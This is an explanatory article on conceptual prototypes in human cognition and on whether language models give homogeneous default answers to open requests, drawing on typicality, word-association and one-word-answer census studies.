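# Conceptual defaults in language models and whether they narrow users' thinking

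## What is a conceptual prototype?

A conceptual prototype is the most typical case of a concept, which people use to judge whether other cases are better or worse examples of it. For most English speakers, a robin is close to the prototype of a bird and a penguin is far from it. Psychologists have studied prototypes since the early 1970s, when experiments began to show that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. The idea is also relevant to large language models because many user requests name a concept without specifying a particular case.

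A model's conceptual default is the case, feature or approach it supplies for a concept when a request leaves the choice open. Suppose a user asks a model to help plan a wedding and gives no other details. The model may ask what kind of wedding the user wants. If it goes straight to a plan, it has to choose a number of guests, a ceremony and a meal, and the plan may well include a white dress, a seated dinner, a cake and speeches. The request also allowed for a registry office followed by a picnic, or three days of celebration with several hundred relatives. A request for help with "a small business" is just as open, and a plan for a coffee shop would settle a question that the user had not yet considered.

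People fill such gaps too. *The Elements of Cognition*, a textbook chapter from Thompson Rivers University, gives the example of someone who hears that there is a bird in the yard. The listener will probably picture something like a robin rather than an eagle or a turkey.

### Typicality and family resemblance

Before the 1970s, most accounts of concepts followed what philosophers call the classical theory, which holds that a concept is a definition, a list of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. For example, something is a bachelor if and only if it is unmarried and a man. Anything that meets the conditions is a member, and no member is a better example than another. Yet people regard apples as more typical fruit than plums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) notes that the classical theory is consistent with this finding but does not explain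 it.

Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, did much of the early work. Her basic method was to give people the name of a category and some of its members, and ask them to rate how well each member fitted their idea or image of what the name means, from 1 (a very good example) to 7. To explain the task, Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, told their subjects that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese is less so, regardless of which they would rather own. People find the task sensible and their ratings are reliable.

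Rosch (1975), in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, reported that the ratings also predict how fast people confirm a sentence of the form "A (member) is a (category)". People agree more quickly that an apple is a fruit than that a plum is. They also name typical members more often when they list examples of a category. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on categorization, people listing furniture are much more likely to write down chairs than bookshelves. Typicality also affects inference. People who are told that robins have more potassium in their blood than humans do readily infer that all birds do, but they are less willing to infer this when told the same thing about penguins.

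To explain why a chair is better furniture than a telephone, Rosch and Mervis borrowed an idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had argued that the things a word covers need have nothing in common. They may overlap as relatives do, a nose here and a chin there, with no trait that runs through the whole family. Rosch and Mervis turned this into a measurement. They took 20 members from each of six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and had 400 students write down the attributes of these items, with 90 seconds for each item and 20 students to an item. Each attribute then received a score, the number of items in the category that have it. The family resemblance of an item is the sum of the scores of its attributes:

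FR(item) = n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ

where n₁ is the number of members of the category that have the item's first attribute, and so on through all k of its attributes. A toy example with four vehicles and five attributes shows the arithmetic.

| Attribute | Car | Bus | Bicycle | Sled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries people | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| Has wheels | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
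| Has a seat | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| Has an engine | yes | yes | no | no | 2 |
| Slides on runners | no | no | no | yes | 1 |
| **Family resemblance** | 12 | 12 | 10 | 5 | |

With the students' real lists, the rank correlation between family resemblance and rated typicality was 0.92 for vehicles and ranged from 0.84 to 0.94 across the six categories. The five most typical vehicles (car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train) had 36 attributes in common. The five least typical (horse, blimp, skates, wheelbarrow and elevator) had two. The gap was smallest for vegetables, where the five most typical had three attributes in common and the five least typical had none. No category had more than one attribute that all 20 members shared.

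These are correlations, and researchers cannot vary the overlap in a natural category to test whether it causes typicality. Rosch and Mervis therefore also built artificial categories out of strings of letters, in which they could control the overlap. Strings that shared more letters with the rest of their category were easier to learn and quicker to identify, and people rated them as more typical. This is better evidence that overlap produces typicality, at least for new categories that people learn in a laboratory.

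When Rosch and Mervis described their findings, students and audiences generally insisted that the members of a category must have many attributes in common, even when every attribute they could think of had a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people who hear a category's name think of its best examples, which do have a lot in common. If that is right, someone who thinks of typical weddings is liable to assume that the dinner and the cake are part of what a wedding is, and may not notice that they are optional.

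### Category production norms

In a rating task, the experimenter supplies the category members. To collect category production norms, researchers give people only the name of a category, ask them to list members, and count how often people give each answer. This task is closer to what a language model does when it answers an open request.

The method dates from 1957, and the best-known norms are those that William Battig and William Montague published in 1969. They gave American students 56 category names and 30 seconds for each to write down as many members as they could. James Van Overschelde and colleagues repeated and extended the exercise in 2004, with 70 categories and more than 600 people for most of them. Kantner and Lindsay (2014), in *Category Exemplars Normed in Canada*, asked students for only the first four members that came to mind and told them not to "try to be fancy or come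 up with odd members". An instruction like that pulls answers toward typical members, which matters when comparing a model's answers with the norms.

The researchers then have to decide what counts as the same answer, for instance whether "couch" and "sofa" are one item or two. After that they can compute how many people named each item, how many named it first, and how early it came on average. Banks and Connell (2022), in *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories*, did this for British speakers, who named members aloud for up to a minute, and had a separate group rate how good an example each item was. The rank correlation between how many people named an item and how typical it was rated was 0.55, so the two are related, but loosely. Kantner and Lindsay's illustration of a production list for birds is eagle, robin, bluejay, cardinal, hawk. Eagle comes first, though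 few people would picture one in the yard. A conceptual default concerns what a model produces, so production norms are a closer human counterpart to it than typicality ratings are, and a model's default for a concept need not be the concept's prototype.

Production norms also differ by country and by decade. American students in 1969 most often named the waltz, the frug, the twist and the foxtrot as dances; by 2004 the leading answers were ballet, tango, salsa and hip hop. Banks and Connell found that 45% of their British participants named cider as an alcoholic drink, against none in the American norms of 2004. Only 20 people answered for each of their categories, so 45% is nine people, and small differences mean little. Larger differences are hard to dismiss. Across all the items named in either country, how often people named each item correlated at only 0.35 between the two countries,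 though the answers for colours and units of time were nearly the same.

People within one country vary as well, and Banks and Connell have a simple measure of how much:

openness = 1 − (average number of members each person names ÷ number of different members the whole group names)

Months of the year score 0.02, since almost everyone named all twelve. Emotions score 0.74, because the average person named seven while the group as a whole named 27. Trees score 0.78. So a group can have clear favourites and still cover far more of a category than any one member does.

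### Exemplars and odd numbers

Psychologists have disagreed about what lies behind typicality. On prototype theory, a person who learns a category stores a summary of it and compares new cases with the summary. Exemplar theory, which Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer put forward in 1978, does without the summary. People remember particular birds, and a new animal seems a good bird to the extent that it resembles many of them. In a common mathematical version, the similarity of two things falls off exponentially with the distance d between them, that is, with how unlike they are. The theories then give different formulas for the typicality of an item i:

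- Prototype theory: typicality(i) = exp(−c · d(i, P)), where P is the summary
- Exemplar theory: typicality(i) = Σⱼ exp(−c · d(i, j)), summed over every remembered member j

The constant c sets how fast similarity falls off. Both formulas make the robin typical, so the theories have been hard to tell apart.

An early experiment by Michael Posner and Steven Keele seemed to favour the summary. They taught people to sort patterns of dots, each a distortion of a prototype that the learners never saw. In the test, people classified the unseen prototype better than new distortions, and almost as well as the patterns they had studied. But people tend to do best on the items they have studied, which suggests that memory for particular cases plays a large part. Evidence from everyday categories also tends to favour exemplars. *Exemplars and prototypes in natural language concepts* (2008) compared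 models of each kind, fitted to typicality ratings for 12 such categories. The exemplar model predicted the ratings better, both on average and for individual people. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on concepts, researchers now largely accept that people use prototypes, exemplars and small theories of how things work, and draw on different ones on different occasions.

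Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman raised a more basic objection in 1983. They asked people to grade odd numbers as examples of "odd number", and people did so, although the concept has an exact definition that every odd number meets equally well. Educated adults will also say that 400 is a better even number than 798. If people grade examples even of exactly defined concepts, their grading cannot show that a concept lacks a definition or that it consists of a prototype. As Croft and Cruse recount in the textbook *Cognitive Linguistics*, Armstrong and her colleagues proposed that a concept has two representations, a core definition that governs its logic and a separate system that gives priority to its most typical features. For most everyday concepts, however, nobody has found such a definition. People also do not always keep the two representations apart, and some insist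 that the angles of a triangle with three unequal sides do not add up to 180 degrees.

The question about defaults doesn't depend on how either dispute is resolved, because it concerns which case appears when the request doesn't specify one. Researchers can count how often each case appears without knowing how the mind or the model works. Rosch wrote in 1978 that she did not intend her principles as a model of how adults process categories. The odd-number result makes the question clearer, because someone who knows exactly what an odd number is may still give the same few when asked for one. Similarly, a model that can list hundreds of trees may still answer "oak" to nearly everyone who asks for a tree.

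Defaults shift with the wording and purpose of a request. People decide on the spot what counts as a good example of "things to take from one's home in case of a fire", based on how valuable and how hard to replace each thing is. Combined concepts also have typical features of their own. A typical pet fish is brightly coloured, though this is not typical of pets or of fish in general. So one cannot predict the default for "a small wedding on a farm" from the defaults for weddings and farms alone.

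### How an assistant model arrives at an answer

To build a language model, developers first train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, and may follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example requests with good answers. In preference optimization, people or other models compare answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers combine these steps in different ways, and the last two overlap.

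The finished model still works by prediction. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the draw. If p is the probability of a token before the adjustment, its probability afterwards is

p(1/T) ÷ (the sum of the same quantity over all tokens)

where p(1/T) stands for p raised to the power 1/T. Take an invented case in which the model has only three answers to a request for a tree: oak at 60%, maple at 30% and pine at 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves these as they are. At 0.5 oak rises to about 78% and pine drops to 2%. At 2 oak falls to about 47% and pine rises to 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the answer is always oak. No positive temperature changes the order, so oak remains the most likely answer throughout.

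When a thousand people ask the same model the same question, with nothing else in the conversation to tell them apart, their answers all come from a single distribution, whereas people who think of a tree unaided each draw on different memories.

### From a default to a narrower range of ideas

The worry that models narrow thinking rests on an argument with three steps: models favour a few cases of a concept, users adopt those cases, and people as a group become more alike as a result. Any one of these steps can fail even if the other two hold.

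People have favourites too, so a model's preference for oak matters only if it is stronger than theirs or is for a different tree. A user may also see a suggestion and ignore it, or may have been about to choose it anyway. To show that users adopt a model's examples, a study has to compare people who saw the model's answer with similar people who did not. Psychologists' work on fixation, the tendency to stay close to an example one has seen, is also relevant.

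The last link is the easiest for users to misjudge from their own experience, because a group's range of ideas can narrow while each member considers more options than before. If 100 couples each think of two kinds of wedding at random from 30 possible kinds, the group will almost certainly think of all 30. If each couple instead asks a model and considers only the same five kinds it offers everyone, each couple considers more than twice as many options, but the group as a whole considers 25 fewer.

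## Do language models have typical cases as people do?

Language models have typical cases in some sense, but how closely these match people's depends on how researchers measure them. Researchers find little agreement when they compare a model's internal representations of words with human typicality ratings. When they ask a model to rate words, its ratings follow people's fairly closely. When they give a model a word and record its first response, the response is often one that many people would give, but the model gives it far more often than people do.

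### Typicality in word vectors

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers called an embedding, which the model's layers then adjust to fit the context. Words that people use in similar ways get similar embeddings, so "apple" lies near "pear" and far from "sofa". If embeddings also captured typicality, "robin" would lie closer to "bird" than "penguin" does.

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in more than 40 models with between 300 million and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They combined ratings from two of Rosch's early studies with those from a 1978 study by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, which gave them 1,049 items in 34 categories. The method requires access to a model's embeddings, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

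They began with the boundaries between categories. An algorithm called k-means sorted the items into as many groups as there are human categories, using only the embeddings and keeping each item close to the centre of its group. Shani and colleagues then compared these groups with the human categories by adjusted mutual information:

AMI = (I − I_chance) ÷ (I_max − I_chance)

Here I is the amount of information an item's group gives about its human category, I_chance is the average amount for a random sorting, and I_max is the maximum possible for any sorting. A score of 0 means the groups match the categories no better than chance, and 1 means they are identical.

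Every model did better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for the input embeddings, which context has not yet changed, and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, a small model that Google released in 2018, scored 0.60, as high as or higher than models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, two sets of word vectors from the early 2010s, did about as well as recent models, so telling fruit from furniture evidently takes little more than statistics on which words occur together.

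For typicality, Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding is to that of its category's name. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They then computed the rank correlation between these similarities and the human ratings:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² ÷ (n · (n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose people rank five birds, from most to least typical, as robin, sparrow, eagle, chicken and penguin, and a model's embeddings put them in the order eagle, chicken, robin, sparrow, penguin. Four of the birds are two places off, so Σd² is 16 and ρ is 0.2.

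Most of the models scored even lower. BERT reached 0.38, but most models that predict the next token, the kind behind today's chatbots, scored under 0.15. The match was weaker still in the layers that separated the categories best.

Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss much of their internal structure. But the low correlations may be partly due to the measure. The similarity of two embeddings depends on how people use the two words, and writers may well put "penguin" and "bird" in the same sentence because a penguin is an unusual bird. A model could also encode typicality in some way other than closeness to the category's name.

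The same study reports that models organize concepts more efficiently than people do. Shani and colleagues scored each grouping of the items by adding a measure of how finely it divides them to a measure of how widely the embeddings spread within each group. Lower scores are better, and the models' groups always scored lower than the human categories. But the models' groups came from k-means, which chooses groups to keep that spread small, and the spread is measured between the model's own embeddings. Human categories were unlikely to score lower on this measure, so the result is weak evidence that people and models organize concepts by different principles.

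### Ratings on request

A chat model can also give ratings when asked, as Rosch's subjects did. Psychologists have started to use models this way because it is cheaper than recruiting people. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking about each word in a fresh conversation, since earlier ratings can influence later ones. The researcher can take the model's most probable rating or average the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If a model assigns 60% to a rating of 6 and 40% to a rating of 7, the average is 6.4. When Conde and colleagues asked models how familiar English words are, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.8, and it rose to 0.9 after they trained models further for the task.

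In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on how strongly they relate to each of 14 things, such as colour, emotion, morality and time. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, fairly close to the roughly 0.89 that the researchers estimate for two separate groups of people. Larger models generally matched people more closely.

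Familiarity and association with colour are different from typicality. Most people know the words "penguin" and "robin" about equally well, though a robin is a more typical bird. Still, these studies show that models can order hundreds of words much as people would, as long as the question names the property to judge. Some of the agreement may come from memory. Conde and colleagues warn that a model's training text may have included the human ratings, and Rosch's have been in print since 1975.

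In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to typicality by having GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, rate short descriptions of particular dogs, teachers, cars and other things as examples of their categories. Its ratings depended partly on how good the thing was, as well as on how common it was.

### What models produce when nobody names the property

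In a word association task, people see a cue word and give the first words that come to mind. In *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) took 490 cues from Small World of Words, a large collection of such responses from about 100 people per cue. They gave each cue 100 times to three chat models that anyone can download, and compared the models' first responses with people's.

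For the cue "beach", 47% of people answered "sand", and people gave 30 different responses in all. Qwen, the largest of the three models, answered "sand" every time. Llama answered "sand" 31% of the time and gave four different responses in all, while Mistral answered "sand" 49% of the time and gave 17 different responses.

To measure variability, Rodriguez and colleagues counted the different first responses to each cue and averaged the counts over all cues. Their measure of typicality starts from the share of people who gave a response:

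typicality of a response = (share of people who gave it − average share) ÷ standard deviation of the shares

The average and standard deviation are calculated from the shares of all the different human responses to the same cue. People gave 30 different responses to "beach", so the average share is about 3%, and "sand" is far above that. A response that nobody gave counts as a share of zero and gets a negative score. Each respondent's score in the table is the average over all its answers, including repeats.

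| | Different responses per cue, temperature 1 | Typicality, temperature 1 | Different responses per cue, temperature 2 | Typicality, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38.4 | 1.67 | – | – |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 14.5 | 1.50 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama (8 billion) | 6.8 | 1.81 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen (32 billion) | 1.4 | 2.56 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

Qwen's answers were more typical of people than people's own answers were, because Qwen nearly always gave a popular response. Many people give an unusual response to some cues, which lowers the human average. Rodriguez and colleagues compare Qwen to a single prototypical participant. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about the most common human response from a hundred Qwen answers, but very little about the other 37 responses.

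Raising the temperature did not make the models more like a group of people. At a temperature of 2, Mistral gave almost as many different responses as people did, but its typicality fell to 0.63, which means that many of the added responses were rare or absent among people's responses. Qwen hardly changed, because it assigned nearly all the probability to one response.

Scores also vary between cues, which the averages don't show. All three models scored below zero on some cues, so a model's most common response is sometimes one that people rarely give. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that larger models are more uniform, but their three models come from different companies and differ in training as well as size. They cite two studies of other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, that also found less variety in models' responses than in people's.

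Other tasks allow for more differences in kind. Besides collecting ratings, Chlapanis and colleagues gave their 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked them to list four properties, situations or associations for each. For "art", a person may list a colourful painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert or creativity. The researchers sorted the answers into sensory and motor content, emotions and other internal states, social content, and purely verbal associations, then compared the mix for each word with the mix in people's answers.

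The models gave many more verbal associations than people did and far fewer emotions and internal states. No model's mix of response types correlated with people's at more than about 0.37, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97. In a separate experiment with 236 abstract words, the correlations were 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people. Larger models matched people no better than small ones did, and models from different companies resembled one another more than they resembled people. Another model sorted the responses into types, but the correlations barely changed when human coders repeated the sorting for three of the models.

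Part of this gap may come from comparing one model with a group of people. The figure of 0.97 comes from comparing two groups, in which individual quirks average out. One person listing four properties of "justice" would also match the group's mix rather poorly, as would a model that lists nearly the same four properties on every run. But repetition alone would not explain why models mention emotions so much less often across the whole list of words, so models and people also differ in what they bring up.

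### Why the results disagree

The contrast between ratings and free lists is clearest in the work of Chlapanis and colleagues, who tested the same 21 models on both. The better models rated how strongly words relate to emotion much as people do, but they seldom mentioned emotion when asked simply what came to mind. So the models had the information but, unlike people, rarely used it unless the request called for it.

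Chlapanis and colleagues also looked for this information inside two of Google's small Gemma models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many components, or features, some of which are interpretable. For most of the 14 dimensions, the best-matching feature correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. These features were the best matches among many candidates, so their correlations are stronger than a typical feature's. When the researchers strengthened a feature linked to social content, the share of social properties in the model's lists rose by 14.7%. Despite the selection of best matches, the results suggest that a network can contain human-like information that does not appear in its free answers. The same could be true of typicality, which would help explain why Shani and colleagues found so little of it using simple distances.

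The results from the two kinds of free response are also more consistent than they first seem. A model that relies heavily on verbal association should do well at word association, where "sand" is a good answer to "beach", and badly at a task in which people draw on feelings and experiences.

Conceptual defaults are also free responses, and for concrete words the evidence suggests that a model's default is often the most common human answer. The larger difference is that the model rarely gives any other answer, while people's answers vary more.

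### The average or the ideal

Even when people agree that a vacation is typical, they could mean that it is the sort most people take or the sort a vacation ought to be. Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe examined this ambiguity in *Normality* (2017). They described six examples of each of eight categories. The high-school teachers, for instance, included one who knows the material but is boring to listen to and one who inspires every student. People rated how average each example was, how ideal it was, and how good or prototypical an example it was of its category. According to Sivaprasad and colleagues, the last rating reflected the other two.

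Bear and colleagues found a similar mixture in *What comes to mind?* (2020), an experiment with an invented hobby called flubbing. Each of 1,200 people saw 100 amounts of time that someone might spend on it, each with a grade for its effect on health. Some people learned that a lot of flubbing is healthy, some that a little is, and some that a middling amount is best. They then reported the first number of minutes that came to mind. When high amounts had the best grades, people's numbers were higher than their own estimates of the average, and when low amounts did, the numbers were lower. When the ideal was in the middle, the two did not differ. The formula that fitted best multiplies how common an amount is by a term that grows with its value:

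P(x) ∝ f(x) · exp(V(x))

P(x) is the chance that amount x comes to mind, f(x) is how often it occurs, and V(x) is how good it is. An amount that is both common and good is therefore the most likely to come to mind.

The pull toward the ideal also appears with familiar quantities. Bear and colleagues' participants estimated average television viewing at 3.38 hours a day and put the ideal at 1.63, and the first number that came to mind was 2.87. The first number fell on the ideal side of the average for 28 of the 39 quantities in their results.

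Sivaprasad and colleagues tried the same with GPT-4. In separate conversations they asked for the average of a quantity, its ideal, and the first number that came to mind, ten times each, and obtained usable answers for 36 quantities. If A is the mean of the answers about the average, I the mean for the ideal and S the mean for the first number, the shift toward the ideal is

α = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

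where sign(A − I) is 1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below. A positive α means that the first number lies on the ideal side of the average. Dividing α by the distance between A and I gives the shift as a fraction of the way to the ideal.

For television, GPT-4's answers were 3.36 hours for the average, 1.85 for the ideal and 3.25 for the first number. The shift is 3.36 − 3.25 = 0.11 hours, or 0.11 ÷ 1.51 = 7% of the way to the ideal, compared with 29% for people. Sivaprasad and colleagues report 0.92 for this example, which is what the formula gives if the average and the ideal are swapped. For 24 of the 36 quantities, the shift was toward the ideal, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

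GPT-4's answers about calories show what is wrong with this test. GPT-4 put the average at 2,400 a day and the ideal at 2,000, but its first numbers averaged 3.7. Although 3.7 calories is not a plausible daily intake, the formula counts it as a shift toward the ideal, six times as large as the gap between the average and the ideal. Of the 36 first numbers, 25 lie between 2 and 4, including those for the percentage of students who cheat on an exam and the minutes a person spends on social media. At a temperature of zero, all of GPT-4's first numbers were between 2 and 4.

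A program that answered 3 to every question would have shifted toward the ideal on 26 of the 36 quantities, two more than GPT-4 did. Most of the quantities are bad habits or misfortunes, for which the ideal is below the average, and most of the averages are well above 3, so any small number tends to count as a shift toward the ideal. GPT-4 may just often give the same number, whatever the quantity, when someone asks it to be spontaneous. *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (2023) had already reported that models are poor at drawing samples even in simple, controlled settings.

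The paper later appeared in revised form as *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), by Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues. In an April 2025 draft, they no longer ask for the first number that comes to mind. They simply ask, for example, how many hours of television a person watches in a day, and they asked GPT-4 such questions about 500 quantities. Of the 444 for which they could compute a shift, 304 (68%) moved toward the ideal. The proportion ranged from 54% to 78% in 13 other models, and in all five pairs of a base model and its chat version, it was higher in the chat version.

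This only partly solves the problem. The new wording should make GPT-4 less likely to give a number it favours regardless of the question, but the draft does not list the answers for the 500 quantities, so readers cannot check whether they are sensible. The draft also reprints the old table, including the answer of 3.7 calories a day, and uses the lack of correlation between the two sets of shifts as evidence that GPT-4's ideals differ from people's. But if many of GPT-4's answers were unrelated to the question, we would expect no correlation, whatever its ideals were.

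Even if a model's answers were sensible, they would be hard to interpret for another reason. Most people get no parking tickets, which is also the ideal, but a few people get a great many and raise the average. A model that reported the most common number, zero, would therefore seem to favour the ideal.

An invented hobby avoids both difficulties, because the researcher chooses the numbers. Sivaprasad and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of 100 weekly amounts of "glubbing", spread evenly around an average of about 45 hours, with grades like those Bear and colleagues had used. The numbers GPT-4 chose averaged 46.7 hours when more glubbing was healthier, 36.5 when less was healthier, and 45.0 when there was no reason to favour either direction. GPT-4 reported the list's average correctly in every case, so it had not misread the list. Its choices still shifted towards the healthier amounts even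 when the prompt told it to make sure that its number followed the distribution.

This is the best evidence that a model's answer can lean toward an ideal, though the lean was less than two hours in one direction and more than eight in the other. The lean also varied between models. When less glubbing was healthier, the answer from Mistral's Mixtral model was slightly above the average.

GPT-4's ratings of examples also lean toward the ideal. Sivaprasad and colleagues reused Bear and Knobe's descriptions and asked GPT-4 to rate how average, how ideal and how good an example each one was, on a scale from 0 to 7. GPT-4 rated a two-month tour of Europe, with a private limousine and a new cuisine every night, 0 for average and 7 for ideal. It rated the tour 6.3 as an example of a vacation, slightly higher than a five-day trip to Florida, which it rated as much more average. In 39 of 46 cases,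 the rating as an example was on the ideal side of the rating for being average.

Some of this comes from the wording. The score for each example combines three questions, one of which asks whether it is a "good example", and GPT-4 seems at times to have taken this to mean a good car or a good hospital. A car that runs on vegetable oil and solar power scored 6.5 on that question and 1.5 on the other two. But GPT-4 did not always favor the ideal. It rated a crowded, slightly understaffed hospital as a better example than a pristine one with a spa and mountain views. How far a default leans toward the ideal probably varies by concept, so it isn't safe to assume that a model will plan either the most common kind of wedding or the best kind.

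## How often do models give the same first answer?

For many everyday categories, nearly every language model gives the same first answer nearly every time. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) put 96 short requests to 105 models, and 95% of their answers to "Name a tree" were "oak". Models agree on first answers much more than people do, though their agreement is far weaker for some categories than for others.

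All but one of the requests have the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Their subjects include fruit, tools, philosophers, deserts, virtues and car brands. The remaining request is "Pick a word." Parikh sent each request up to eight times to each model between July and October 2026, always in a new conversation, with no other instructions and at a temperature of 1. The models came from more than twenty developers and ranged in age from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1. A program checked whether answers were the same word. It ignored capitalization and punctuation, and merged plurals with singulars and "t-rex" with "tyrannosaurus".

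Many other studies compare embeddings or have another model judge how similar two texts are, so their results depend on what counts as similar. Exact matching avoids this problem but ignores degrees of difference, so "maple" and "baobab" count as equally different from "oak".

### Modal share, effective number and surprisal

The modal answer to a question is the most frequent one, and its modal share is the fraction of all answers that match it. If 95 answers to "Name a tree" consist of 89 oaks, four maples, one pine and one willow, the modal answer is "oak" and its modal share is 89 ÷ 95, or 94%.

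Modal share says nothing about the other answers, which could all be the same word or all different. The effective number of answers takes them into account. It is the number of equally common answers that would give the same spread as the one observed:

effective number = exp(−Σ p · ln p)

where p is the share of each answer and the sum covers all the different answers. Four equally common trees give an effective number of 4. In the example it is only 1.3, although four different trees appear.

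Surprisal measures how unlikely an answer is under a reference set of answers, in bits. For each model, Parikh's reference set is the answers that all the other models gave to the same request:

surprisal = −log₂((times the other models gave this answer + 1) ÷ (all answers from the other models + number of different answers))

The different answers include any that only the model under test gave. Without the added 1, an answer that no other model gave would have infinite surprisal.

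If the other models gave the 95 answers above, and the model under test says "oak" six times, "maple" once and "baobab" once, there are five different answers in total, so the denominator is 95 + 5 = 100. "Oak" scores −log₂(90/100), or 0.15 bits, "maple" scores −log₂(5/100), or 4.3 bits, and "baobab" scores 6.6 bits. The model's average is about 1.5 bits. Each additional bit means an answer is half as likely among the other models. A model's overall score is its average over all its answers in all categories.

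### The most common answers

| Request | Most common answer | Modal share |
|---|---|---|
| A desert | Sahara | 99% |
| A tree | oak | 95% |
| A tool | hammer | 95% |
| A vegetable | carrot | 92% |
| A fruit | apple | 83% |
| Any word | serendipity | 46% |
| A gemstone | diamond | 30% |
| A virtue | honesty | 23% |

In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses, and across all categories the median share for the most common answer was 58%. Answers for reptiles, sounds and smells were spread nearly as widely as those for virtues. "Pick a word" allows any word in English, yet "serendipity" made up 372 of the 816 answers, while the next most common word, "apple", had 44. The models gave 122 different words in all, so a category can have many different answers and still have one strong favourite.

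The average modal share was 64% among the 87 models from major developers and 56% among the other 18, which are mostly small or tuned to play characters, so weak or unusual models do not account for the agreement. The two groups had the same most common answer in 82 categories. The 105 models are not independent, however. Sixteen are versions of GPT, for example, and successive versions of a model may share much of their training. Even so, a share of 95% requires agreement across many developers.

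Parikh suggests that a person who consults three assistants is drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution. How much this matters depends on the category. If each answer is a random draw from the pooled answers, all three assistants will say "oak" about 86% of the time. In the median category, where the most common answer has a 58% share, all three will give that answer about 20% of the time. For virtues, all three will say "honesty" about 1% of the time.

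### Second choices

When models don't give the most common answer, they often give the same alternative. Of the condiments other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. Tesla made up 95% of the inventors other than Edison, broccoli 83% of the vegetables other than carrot, and mango 77% of the fruits other than apple.

These percentages can rest on few answers. Of the 828 vegetables the models gave, about 66 were not carrots, and roughly 55 of those were broccoli. Seven models that said "broccoli" on every run would be enough to produce that number. The census also did not include a request for a second vegetable after a model said "carrot", so the result covers only models that gave a different first answer. It suggests that switching to one of those models often leads to one particular alternative.

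### Which models conform most

Scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conformist model, to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft. The table shows these two models and four others.

| Model | Average surprisal (bits) | Answers other than the favourite | Answers no other model gave | Different answers ÷ runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5.30 | 73% | 32% | 0.62 |
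| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.23 | 55% | 8% | 0.45 |
| WizardLM-2 | 3.04 | 55% | 7% | 0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.76 | 41% | 0% | 0.20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.41 | 35% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 21% | 0% | 0.15 |

A model that gives the same answer in all eight runs scores 0.125 in the last column, so Claude Opus 4.5's answers hardly varied. Gemini 3.6 Flash, Muse Spark 1.3 and Grok 4.5 were also among the most conformist. The 53 models from leading American developers averaged 1.54 bits, and the 27 from Chinese developers averaged 1.59. Small open models averaged 2.33, and models tuned by a community or for role-play averaged 2.50.

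A high score does not always mean useful variety. Parikh checked 22 of the answers that only Phi-4 gave and found that 15 belonged to their categories. Most of the other seven, such as "barometer" for a type of weather, did not.

A model can score high by having steady preferences of its own or by varying its answers from run to run. Claude Fable 5 has steady preferences and named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight runs. WizardLM-2 mostly varies its answers. When Parikh repeated the census at a temperature of zero, WizardLM-2's score fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest of all, while Phi-4's fell to 3.32 and remained the highest. This test works only for the 58 models whose providers apply the requested temperature. The other 47, including every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5, varied as much as before.

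Newer models are not consistently more alike. Parikh compared successive releases in six families and found that surprisal tended to fall over time, with a rank correlation of −0.27. But the families have come to include more small, fast models, and when Parikh compared small and large models separately, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen did move toward the common answers. Claude did too, until Fable 5 (1.76), Opus 5 (1.67) and Sonnet 5.5 (1.98) moved away from them, while Fable 5.1 (1.30) and Opus 5.5 (1.35) stayed closer. DeepSeek's surprisal rose from 1.61 to 3.23, then fell to about 1.8.

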